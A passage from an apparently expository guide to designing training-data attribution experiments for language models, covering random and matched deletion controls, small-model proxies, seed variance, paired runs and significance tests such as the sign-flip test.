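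They used a shorter test instead. Starting from a checkpoint at step 100,000, they trained for 100 steps with about 1% of the text taken from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and once with all of them together. They had to leave out the memorisation experiment because it requires text to be absent from the start.

The researchers checked the method on ordinary benchmarks, which often contain related questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so the method can detect interference. They found no significant interference between their own experiments at step 100,000 or at a much later checkpoint, and the results were similar for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The full run also reproduced the main findings of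 five earlier studies.

This is good evidence that researchers can test small, unrelated changes in the same training run, though 100 steps may be too few to reveal interactions that build up slowly. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when experiments change a large share of the data or target similar behaviours. The grammar deletions by Dai and colleagues would be poorly suited to a shared run for both reasons, because each removed 2.5% of the corpus and a sentence that helps with one construction may also help with another.

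### Small models as stand-ins

Another way to save compute is to run the experiment on a small model and assume that a large one would respond similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption by training models of different sizes on ten corpora. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the corpora that gave a small model a low loss did the same for a model with 760 million parameters.

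The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated highly with those of the large model, even though training it took 175 times less compute. On some tests the correlation held even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses, because its loss still varied with the corpus. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters, was less reliable. It tracked the large model well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

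These comparisons were between whole corpora, such as Wikipedia and text chosen by a selection method, so they do not show that deleting a few thousand sentences would have the same effect at both sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues studied the influence of individual training examples, but only in image models. On one large image dataset, influence scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did. However, the large model's own scores had a linear datamodeling score of only about 0.21, so using smaller models could not reduce accuracy by much.

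An average effect can hold across model sizes even when the effects on individual test items differ. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) compared the same training sets in models with 25 million and 1 billion parameters, using artificial worlds to test whether models learn the direction of cause and effect. One training set produced more reversed answers than another at both sizes. But of the 17 worlds that the small model reversed, the large one reversed only 6, about as many as expected by chance. The results for individual worlds had a rank correlation of 0.87 between seeds at the small size and only 0.08 between the two sizes. Experiments on a small model might therefore show which training set is better on average without showing which test items it will help in a larger model.

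Rankings of training examples partly transfer between models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores from one model to filter fine-tuning data for another. Scores from another model were useful even across model families, but a model's own scores usually worked best, and scores from a model closer in size were not always better. In pretraining, Chen and colleagues used a 14-million-parameter model to find patterns that strengthen induction heads, then generated synthetic text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score of a 160-million-parameter model by about 10%, compared with 3% for text based on the larger model's own patterns.

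The size of an effect is harder to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text had a larger effect, relative to training on unfiltered text, as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the loss on medical text of a model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder, using less than a 7,000th of the compute. Their smaller models would have understated this effect. A model can also be too small to show any effect. When Bordt and Pawelczyk added the same mathematics problems to the training data of several models, performance improved at 546 million parameters and above, but the 179-million-parameter model did badly even on the easiest problems.

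Training settings can matter as much as size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 corpora using small models and larger ones with up to 1 billion parameters. In one comparison, a slight increase in the small model's learning rate reversed which of two corpora looked better. They explain such reversals with an approximation for one training step:

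Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val·∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ

Here η is the learning rate, ℓ the training loss, ℓ_val the loss on held-out text, and H the Hessian of ℓ_val. The first term measures how well training on the text moves the model towards lower held-out loss. The second measures how much of that benefit the step loses because the loss surface is curved, and it grows with the square of the learning rate.

Suppose corpus A has a gradient product of 1 and a curvature term ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ of 4, while corpus B has 0.8 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by about 0.0080. At 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so B looks better.

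Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. They compared the small models' rankings with those of a larger model whose settings they had tuned separately for each corpus. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates but above 0.92 at much lower ones.

Their results also show that whether to give every model the same settings depends on the question being asked. A developer looking for the best corpus should tune the settings for each one, as they would in practice. A researcher who wants to know what certain documents contributed to a particular training process should keep the settings fixed, because otherwise the measured effect will include the effect of tuning. A small model can help with either question, but Matlin and colleagues point out that although a successful trial justifies a larger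 test, it doesn't prove that the result will hold at every scale.

### What to hold equal

Before training, researchers should check that the targeted, random and unchanged runs share the following, except where the difference is itself under study:

- **Starting point:** the same initial weights or checkpoint, with the same optimizer state.
- **Unchanged text:** the same sequences in the same batches and order.
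- **Schedule:** the same number of steps, with the same learning rate at each step.
- **Batch:** the same number of active sequences or tokens, and the same rule for averaging their gradients.
- **Amount of change:** the same number of tokens and, as far as possible, documents in the targeted and random runs.
- **Timing of change:** interventions at the same steps, with copies spread out in the same way.
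- **New material:** replacement text from the same source, and rewriting by the same procedure.
- **Computing setup:** the same hardware and software, plus repeated runs on the unchanged text to measure the remaining noise.
- **Testing:** the same questions, prompts, scoring rules and checkpoints, all chosen before comparing the runs.

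## What does a random control rule out, and what does it miss?

Suppose researchers hold other conditions equal and find that deleting the targeted examples lowers a score more than deleting the same amount of random text. They can conclude that the targeted set affected the score more than a typical set of that size would, but the cause may not be the property they selected for.

### What the random control removes from the comparison

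Deleting a targeted set of examples also leaves the model with less text and changes the batches that contained them. A random deletion of the same size has the same two side effects, so the difference between the two results is an estimate of the effect of removing those particular examples rather than random ones.

An experiment without a random control shows why the amount of text is a problem. In *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on storing gradients more compactly, researchers ranked 232,585 blocks of text by their influence on each of ten test passages. For each passage, they deleted the top quarter of the blocks and retrained a small GPT-2 model. Perplexity on the passage rose by 13.1 on average. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so higher is worse.) Deleting the bottom quarter lowered perplexity by 4.2.

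All the models made three passes through their text, so those with a quarter deleted took about 65,000 training steps instead of 87,000. Both changes therefore include the effect of shorter training, as *LoRIF* acknowledges. Deleting a random quarter would have measured that effect. The models with the top and bottom quarters deleted took the same number of steps, so the gap of about 17 points between them doesn't include it.

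The random control also accounts for the disturbance to training, such as noisier updates from masking part of a batch, as long as it makes the same change at the same steps as the targeted intervention.

A random control helps account for run-to-run noise only if researchers repeat it. A single random deletion gives one score, which could be high or low by luck. Several random deletions show the range of scores that deletions of this size tend to produce, and the targeted result should fall clearly outside that range. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) similarly includes random training samples as a baseline for noise.

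### Random choice is not random assignment

In a clinical trial, researchers divide patients at random between a drug and a placebo. Before treatment, the two groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has measured. If the drug group recovers faster by more than chance would explain, the drug is the only systematic difference that could have caused it.

A random control in a training-data experiment doesn't by itself show why the targeted examples mattered. Chance picks the control examples, but a ranking picks the targeted ones, so the two groups may differ in more than the property being ranked. Suppose a basketball coach benches the three tallest players for a few games, then benches three players at random. If the team does worse without the tallest three than without the random three, the tallest three mattered more. But they may also be the most experienced players, in which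 case the coach hasn't learned whether height was the reason.

If two training runs share a seed and a schedule and differ only in which examples were removed, the deletions caused any difference in the results beyond computing noise. But the comparison doesn't show which property of the targeted set was responsible. An influence ranking might favour passages that are long, hard to predict, repetitive or from one unusual website, and a random sample of the corpus will contain fewer such passages.

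Social scientists who study the effects of text face a similar problem. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) discusses experiments in which people read descriptions of a candidate. Researchers can assign whole descriptions at random, but usually can't assign their features separately. If the descriptions that mention military service are also the most warmly written, random assignment will show that they win more support, but not why. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) likewise separates the effect of assigning a label to a text from the effect of changing only the feature the label stands for.

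Rewriting the text only partly solves the problem, because edits meant to change one feature usually change others too, as *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns.

True random assignment is possible when each example has its own outcome. A researcher who has planted 1,000 invented facts in a corpus could choose 500 at random, delete the documents that state them, train one model, and compare its accuracy on the two halves. The halves otherwise differ only by chance, so a large gap must come from the deletion. This design doesn't work for an induction head, because all the text contributes to the same score.

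### Stronger controls

To find out why the targeted set mattered, researchers can compare it with examples that share one of its suspected features. Each control in the table tests a different rival explanation.

| Control examples | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar to the targeted ones in length, word frequency and source | Any text of this general kind would have the same effect |
| Ranked highest by BM25 | Sharing words with the test is enough |
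| In the same format as the test | Sharing a format is enough |
| High loss or large gradients | Any text that moves the weights a long way would do |
| High influence on an unrelated behaviour | The text is useful for everything |
| Lowest influence on the target behaviour | The ranking is no better than an arbitrary order |
| Containing the same n-grams | Short repeated phrases are enough |

Matching the controls to the targeted sentences on length and word frequency, as Dai and colleagues did, rules out only those two features as explanations. The targeted sentences could still differ from the controls in topic or sentence structure. Researchers should therefore list the features they matched and report how close the match was.

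BM25 is a demanding control when test items contain distinctive words, but it may then pick the same documents as the influence ranking. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, each invented function had a name the model had never seen, so BM25 could find the right documents from the name alone. If deleting the documents BM25 picked did as much harm in such a case as deleting those the influence ranking picked, keyword search would have been good enough, but the influence ranking would not have been wrong. It helps to report how many documents the two sets share.

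Yu and colleagues worded some irrelevant documents like the test questions, but these documents don't contain the answers, so deleting them would also be a useful control.

Influence rankings can also favour text that resembles the test only in format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, 2026) put questions from each of five benchmarks into seven answer formats, including true/false, four lettered options and JSON (a structured data format), and compared the gradients of the answers. After they corrected for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in similar formats had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark in two very different formats had a similarity of about 0. This pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

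The same preference appears in data selected for training. Kim and colleagues studied the examples that LESS, the method based on gradient cosines, had picked from a pool of 270,000 to prepare a model for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the selected examples as in the whole pool. A random control from that pool would contain far fewer of them, so a model trained on the selected examples might score higher on MMLU than one trained on the control only because it had more practice at answering with a letter.

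Kim and colleagues recommend controls with the same format for this reason. They did not retrain any models, and they note that matching the format often improves scores. Their evidence therefore challenges the explanation that gradient methods find examples of the right skill, but it doesn't show that the selected data are useless.

**High loss or large gradients.** Some examples rank highly for almost any test question. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, cite earlier findings that these are often outliers, mislabelled examples or high-loss examples. They tested how well a combination of ten training examples' gradients could reproduce a test example's gradient. The examples that two influence methods ranked highest did far worse than ten random ones.

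The test itself may explain part of that result, because the weights in the combination had to add up to 1, so large gradients could not be scaled down to fit a small one. Even so, the result suggests that highly ranked examples can be very different from typical text. A control made of high-loss or large-gradient examples tests whether that difference alone explains the effect. This control is especially important when the influence scores are not normalised.

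**Influence on another behaviour.** This control ranks text by the same scoring method but for a different target, so it is good at detecting text that is useful for everything. In the grammar experiments of Dai and colleagues, deleting the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting those selected for another phenomenon lowered it by a median of 0.3. The second target needs to be unrelated to the first. Two forms of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this sketch", "this old sketch") shared 38% of their selected sentences, and deleting the sentences selected for either form lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

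**Lowest influence.** The lowest-influence examples may be those with scores near zero or those with strongly negative scores. Deleting near-zero examples should make little difference, while deleting strongly negative ones should improve the behaviour, as deleting the bottom quarter did in *LoRIF*. A ranking that correctly predicts both improvement and harm is more convincing than one that predicts only harm. It is weaker evidence for a ranking if deleting its highest-scoring examples has a larger effect than deleting near-zero ones, because some near-zero examples may be short or nearly empty passages from which a model learns little of anything.

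A control can be matched on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For example, "the cat sat" is a 3-gram if each word is one token. This control suits behaviours such as copying, for which repeated phrases are an obvious alternative explanation. Chen and colleagues used a version of it for induction heads.

Matching the control set more closely to the targeted text isn't always better. If repetition builds induction heads, then deleting an equally repetitive control set will damage them too, and the gap between the effects of the two deletions will shrink. The small gap would be evidence that the targeted text mattered because it was repetitive, not that it didn't matter.

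Matching on many features can also leave researchers without a control set. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* discusses the extreme case, in which a description of the texts is so detailed that it perfectly predicts which ones received the treatment, so no treated text has an untreated counterpart. If the targeted set contains nearly all the long, repetitive tables in a corpus, too few will remain for researchers to delete a matching set.

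### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Researchers train a small model and score one induction head from 0 to 1 for how reliably it attends to the right earlier token. They then retrain the model three times, each time using a different method to choose which 10% of the text to delete from the formation window. The matched examples resemble the targeted ones in length, source and repetitiveness.

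| Training text | Head score | Further drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.45 | |
| Random examples deleted | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Matched examples deleted | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Targeted examples deleted | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The total drop after the targeted deletion is 0.15, and it splits into three parts:

0.45 − 0.30 = (0.45 − 0.44) + (0.44 − 0.38) + (0.38 − 0.30)

- **Amount of text: 0.01, or 7% of the drop.** Losing a tenth of the text and disturbing the batches made almost no difference.
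- **Surface features: 0.06, or 40%.** Text of the same length, source and repetitiveness did more harm than random text when deleted, although the ranking had not selected it.
- **Remainder: 0.08, or 53%.** The targeted examples did more harm than others that looked similar.

With only the random control, the researchers would have seen a gap of 0.14 and might have credited all of it to what they thought the influence scores had found. The matched control shows that picking text with three simple features could have produced nearly half of that gap without influence scores.

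The remainder is harder to interpret. It may reflect real information in the influence scores about how text helps form the head, but it could also come from an unmatched feature, such as large gradients or a particular kind of markup. The match may also have been loose. If the targeted passages repeat a phrase eight times on average and the matched ones only five, some of the 0.08 is due to repetition. If identical runs vary by 0.02, the drop of 0.01 could easily be noise, and the other two figures are also less precise than they look.

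The remainder can also be too small. Some matched examples may teach the head in the same way as the targeted ones but rank below the cutoff. The harm from deleting them is then wrongly attributed to surface features.

Researchers can't always subtract the effects of several controls, because those effects may overlap. Suppose they also delete a set of examples with large gradients, and the score falls to 0.39, which is 0.05 below the random control. Subtracting both this 0.05 and the earlier 0.06 from the gap of 0.14 would leave 0.03. But if long, repetitive passages also have large gradients, the two controls partly measure the same effect, and the subtraction counts it twice. To account for all these features, the researchers need a single control set that matches the targeted set on length, repetition and gradient size.

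### Behaviours that should not change

The controls so far vary which text researchers delete, but researchers can also vary what they measure. The medical paper *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* defines a negative control outcome as one that the treatment could not plausibly affect. If people who received a flu vaccine also had fewer broken bones than other people, the two groups probably differed in some way before vaccination.

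In a training-data experiment, this kind of check mainly detects general damage, which is why Nadkarni and colleagues also tested facts they had not targeted. Chen and colleagues made a similar check after adding text to strengthen induction heads. Three Pythia models trained with the added text had losses on Wikipedia text and on the answers to factual questions close to those of models trained without it.

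Loss is a better control outcome than accuracy here, because small models answer few factual questions correctly and so have little accuracy to lose.

The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* adds that the control outcome should be open to the same bias as the main outcome. For example, an ability that the model learned before the deletion began is a poor check on an ability that was forming at the time, because the earlier ability may be much harder to disrupt. The paper also says that researchers should state the expected source and direction of the bias beforehand.

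Even a good control outcome can mislead. *Negative controls*, a paper on the limits of such controls, notes that biases in opposite directions can cancel and produce a null result. For example, deleting computer code from a language model's training data might worsen its predictions of code and improve its predictions of ordinary prose, leaving the average loss unchanged. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of text would reveal this.

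A change in the control outcome is also ambiguous. The model may be damaged generally, or the two behaviours may depend on the same text, as with the two forms of agreement above. Even if only the intended behaviour changes, the reason is still unknown. For example, highly repetitive text might affect induction heads and little else, whether a researcher finds it with influence scores or by counting repeated phrases.

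### When the control itself fails

A single small random set can be unusual by luck, so an experiment that uses only one may get a misleading baseline. If 1% of the examples in a corpus matter for a behaviour, a random set of 50 will contain none of them about 61% of the time, one about 31% of the time, and two or more about 9% of the time. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a new draw for each seed, shuffling the training set again and deleting the first 50 to 300 examples. The make-up of a random set of 100,000 examples varies much less, and the noise comes mostly from training.

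Noise in the control can make a targeted effect look larger. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the reference models averaged 73.6% accuracy on one type of agreement. Deleting matched random sentences raised the average to 76.5%, while the targeted deletion lowered it to 64.2%. The targeted deletion therefore reduced accuracy by about 12 points relative to the control and about 9 relative to the reference models. Reporting both differences shows how much of the larger one comes from the control.

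A random control can include targeted examples. In the invented example, the researchers deleted 10% of the text. If they drew the random examples from all the text in the window, about a tenth of those examples would also be in the targeted set. Assuming that effects add up, deleting those shared examples alone would lower the head score by about 0.015, more than the 0.01 drop in the random control. The drop credited to the amount of text could then be entirely due to targeted examples.

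Researchers can avoid the overlap by excluding the targeted examples from the random draw, as Dai and colleagues did, but this slightly changes what the control measures. It now measures the effect of removing a tenth of the text drawn only from untargeted examples, rather than a typical tenth of the whole corpus.

Exclusion also leaves near-duplicates of the targeted examples in the pool. If a corpus contains fifty versions of a news report and the targeted set includes twenty-five of them, a control matched on wording may well include the other twenty-five. The two deletions will then have similar effects, and the ranking will seem worthless even if it was right about the report's importance. Removing the near-duplicates from the pool prevents this.

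Matching the targeted and random deletions by documents instead of tokens often favours the researchers' hypothesis. Influence scores that aren't normalised tend to be higher for long passages, so the targeted deletion tends to remove more tokens. This problem doesn't arise in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because every training sequence in Pythia has the same number of tokens.

Chen and colleagues found that induction heads continued to develop even when they masked a random 95% of the training examples in the window, so it is unsurprising that removing 10% or less at random had a negligible effect. That result rules out the amount of text removed as the explanation for the targeted effect. But the random control is a weak comparison, because almost any selection that affected the heads at all would have a larger effect.

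A more informative test is to delete more text at random until it does as much harm as the targeted deletion. For example, deleting the 10% of the text with the highest influence scores might delay the formation of an induction head. If it takes deleting 97% at random to cause the same delay, the targeted examples are unusually important, but if 15% is enough, they are only slightly more useful than average.

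## How many training runs are needed?

Even with a well-matched control, a result may not recur with another seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. The scores barely moved, so they spent several weeks building five more training sets. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

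### Test items are not training runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that the Greek test, which had 1,000 questions, has a sampling error of ±3.4 points. A longer test would reduce this error but not the differences between seeds, because every question goes to the same model and one unlucky run can make many answers wrong at once. In one case, a new seed cut a model's accuracy on logic items whose answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead.

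If researchers average a score over R runs and J test items, its variance is roughly

σ²_run/R + σ²_item/J

Adding items shrinks only the second term. With R = 1, researchers can't estimate σ_run, the standard deviation between runs. Weighing a thousand tomatoes from one fertilised plant and a thousand from one unfertilised plant compares the two plants precisely but gives little evidence about the fertiliser. The unit of replication, the thing a study has to repeat, is the plant in the tomato example and the training run in these experiments.

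*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a method that accounts for both kinds of error by resampling the seeds as well as the test items. It still needs a reasonable number of seeds, since resampling three can produce only ten combinations.

### How much pretraining varies

Pretraining is often steadier than the Greek example, but some runs go badly wrong. Among 50 Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers, both among the ten seeds at 410 million parameters, the largest size they studied. The loss spiked during these runs and accuracy dropped. A study at that size with one run per condition would have had a one in five chance of drawing an outlier as its reference model.

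Results also vary between training runs in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks differed greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the two sources of randomness separately, with five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances of the two sources added, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either source alone produces most of the variation, so fixing just one removes little noise.

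Some measures can be very unstable even when the average noise is low. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. The gap between the best and worst seed was usually small, but in a tenth of cases it was at least eight times the median gap. Phenomena with lower accuracy tended to be less stable.

Some abilities are either present or absent at the end of a run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether the Pythia seed runs could continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do this, though at different steps, but some of the smaller models never did.

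When some runs learn a skill and others don't, an average score describes the results poorly, so it's better to report how many runs succeeded. Comparing these counts reliably takes many runs. If 7 of 10 control models learn a skill and only 3 of 10 do after a targeted deletion, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about 9% of the time. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used 80 reinitialised models for each data mixture.

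### Pairing runs

Researchers can remove some of the noise by pairing runs. For each of several seeds, they train a targeted model and a control model from the same initial weights, with the shared text in the same order, and subtract one score from the other. If the scores in each arm have standard deviation σ and the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ, the differences have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ).

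The saving can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of unpaired runs needed in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ at the 5% level:

n ≈ 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

If σ is 4.4 points, as they estimated, detecting an effect of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. Both were more than their budget allowed. Pairing multiplies these numbers by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of ρ = 0.8 would reduce 40 runs per arm to 8 pairs. These figures are rough because the estimate of σ comes from three runs, one of which was much worse than the others.

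*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with pretraining that began on artificial bracket sequences. Over three seeds, the average score of the ordinary models varied by 0.5 points, but the gain over the ordinary model with the same seed varied by only 0.2, from 1.7 to 1.9. On a grammar test, however, the same-seed difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so even the direction of that effect was unclear after pairing.

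Shared seeds can't remove all the chance variation within a pair, because training amplifies small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches with no other randomness. Changing a single weight early in training made the copies diverge. The same change had much less effect later, and pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones.

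Deleting text also changes the weights slightly, whatever its content. The targeted and random runs therefore diverge partly by chance, and only repeating them over several seeds averages this out. Pairing should work better when runs start from a late checkpoint than when they start from scratch. Hardware can also add noise, as Nadkarni and colleagues found when they repeated runs on unchanged text.

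It also helps to check what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed changed the initial weights but not the data order, so the reported variation is only a lower bound. In Pythia, a new seed changes even the training sequences, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. Researchers therefore can't use a list of influential sequences from one seed to decide what to delete for another. They have to identify the underlying documents or recalculate the scores.

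### The smallest possible p-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the intervention has no effect. With few runs, it can't be very small, however large the effect.

The sign-flip test is a simple method for paired runs. If the targeted deletion does no more than the random one, each paired difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the signs. The one-sided p-value is the fraction of these assignments that give a total at least as large as the observed total.

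Suppose that in five pairs of training runs, the targeted deletion lowers accuracy by 6, 5, 4, 3 and −1 points more than the random deletion. These differences total 17. Of the 32 possible sign assignments, only two give a total of at least 17 (this one and the one with every sign positive), so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. If all five differences had been positive, it would have been 1/32, or about 0.03. With three pairs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/8. Researchers who did not predict the direction in advance would use a two-sided test, which doubles these minimums.

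*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with five seeds on text designed to strengthen a preference for one sentence pattern with certain verbs. The preference score rose by between 0.66 and 0.84, while in the control models it changed by between −0.02 and 0.06. The sign-flip p-value is still 1/32, the lowest possible with five pairs, and it would have been the same if all five gaps had been tiny but in the same direction. A t-test would give a much smaller value, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five runs are too few to check that. Dai and colleagues also had five pairs for each grammatical phenomenon, so a sign-flip test could not have given them a p-value below 1/32 either.

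Another option is to compare one targeted deletion with K random deletions of the same size. If the targeted set is no different from a random one, it has a 1/(K + 1) chance of doing the most harm. Reaching p = 0.05 therefore takes 19 random deletions.

| Pairs or random draws | Smallest p, sign-flip test | Smallest p, ranking against random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.167 |
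| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 19 | 0.000002 | 0.05 |

The sign-flip test needs far fewer training runs, but it supports a narrower claim if every pair uses the same random set. Results from twenty seeds could then be strong evidence that the targeted set matters more than that one random set, which may be unusual. Drawing a new random set for each seed largely avoids this problem.

### A test with 2,550 training runs

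Measuring the effect of single examples takes far more runs because each effect is small. *LoRIF* reports an unusually thorough test. The researchers took 1,024 Wikipedia sequences and picked 50 at random before calculating any influence scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and 50 more times with a different one of the chosen sequences left out, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs.

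The runs for each seed shared their initial weights and data order. Deleting a sequence left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight, so all other text stayed in place. The researchers measured how each deletion changed the loss on 487 test passages and averaged the changes over the 50 seeds. For each passage, they then calculated the rank correlation between the measured and predicted effects. This correlation averaged 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores larger gradients.

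These correlations are moderate, and they are informative because the researchers chose the deletions at random instead of testing only high-ranking examples. The 95% intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA, were calculated by resampling only the test passages. All the passages share the same 50 deletions and the same training runs, so a different set of 50 deletions might move both averages outside these intervals.

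Noise in the measured effects also lowers the correlation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relationship for tests that compare predictions with retraining on random subsets:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the true effects. For models trained on random halves of the data, λ was 0.39 for GPT-2 and 3.43 for an image classifier. With one seed per subset (R = 1), the GPT-2 correlation would appear about 15% too low, and the image classifier's would appear to be less than half its true value.

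Deleting one sequence has a much smaller effect than deleting half the corpus, so λ is probably much larger in the *LoRIF* test. If λ were 50, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.40 even with 50 seeds.

Vary and colleagues also show how to use fewer runs. With two seeds per subset, researchers can estimate the noise and correct for it, which leaves more runs for new subsets. This method matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed method with between a fifth and half as many runs.

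### Influence as a hypothesis test

Influence scores can change from run to run, so *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by how clearly an effect stands out from training noise. Suppose we train many models with a set of examples S and many without it, then measure each model's loss on a test question. The easier it is to guess correctly from one model's loss whether its training data included S, the more influential S is.

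Let α be the probability of wrongly guessing that S was absent, and β the probability of wrongly guessing that it was present. If the losses with and without S follow normal distributions with equal variance, one number describes the influence:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so μ is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. If α is 5% and β is 20%, μ is about 2.5. A deletion that shifts a score by 2 points has a μ of size 2 if the standard deviation across runs is 1 point, and 0.5 if it is 4 points. Like the distributional influence of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, this definition compares distributions of models.

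Panda and colleagues explain why an average can be a poor summary of how deleting a training example affects a model. Suppose that deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both deletions raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. A developer who trains once should expect to see a gain only from the first deletion, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would prefer the second.

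Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE estimates it from one. At many points in that run, it computes how similar the test question's gradient is to the gradient of a batch that includes S and to the gradient of a batch that doesn't. It then measures how distinguishable the two sets of similarity values are.

In one test, the researchers added 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set for Llama 3.1 8B. On average over three runs, f-INE ranked more than 60% of them in the top fifth of the data, compared with 44% for LESS. Its scores also varied less between runs.

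The estimate still doesn't closely match the definition. Values from successive points in one run are not independent. Panda and colleagues subtract the signal from a second model to reduce this problem, but they do not observe the variation between many complete runs. The algorithm also tries many thresholds for separating the two collections and keeps the largest μ, which exaggerates the score. A high f-INE score is useful for choosing examples to delete, but the retraining test is still needed.

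### Decisions to make before seeing the results

A p-value is valid only if the researchers did not choose the comparison because its result looked good. They should therefore choose the main outcome, the amount of data to remove and the checkpoint before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did something similar in a later experiment, setting targets in advance for three faults they hoped to fix. One measure, how often the model obeyed a request to think in English, improved by 9.1 points, which they reported as short of the target.

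Results can change considerably with the amount of data removed, so reporting only one removal size could be misleading. *LoRIF* tested four sizes, each with three paired seeds. Deleting the top quarter of the blocks, the largest size, raised perplexity by 13.1, while deleting only the 128 highest-ranked blocks raised it by 0.9. LoRIF's advantage over LoGRA in finding harmful deletions was clearly above zero only at the largest size.

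*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that benchmarks whose scores vary more between the last few checkpoints of a single run also tend to vary more between seeds. Researchers can therefore use a single run to identify benchmarks that are likely to be noisy and avoid them, or decide in advance to average scores over several checkpoints.

Neither approach is enough for an ability that appears suddenly, because at a fixed checkpoint one run may have acquired it while another has not yet done so. In that case, a better outcome to measure is the training step at which the score first passes a set threshold.

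Test items used to select training data should not also be used to measure the effect. Suppose researchers have 1,000 sentence pairs that test reflexives such as "himself". If they calculate influence scores on all 1,000, the ranking will partly favour training sentences that suit the particular words in those pairs. Deleting these sentences will then hurt accuracy on the same pairs more than it hurts the model's grammar in general. It is better to select with 500 pairs and measure with the other 500, with no near-copies shared between the two halves. For an induction head, the final test needs new random sequences.

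The seeds used when selecting text matter for the same reason. If the selection scores come from one run, testing a general claim about the selected text requires training without that text, using new seeds.

Picking the largest of several measured effects overstates the true effect, even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose a deletion lowers the score of each of ten induction heads by 0.03, and each measured drop has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the largest measured drop will average 0.061, about twice the true effect. If the deletion did nothing, the largest drop would still average 0.031. Heads in the same run share some of their noise, as do neighbouring checkpoints, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

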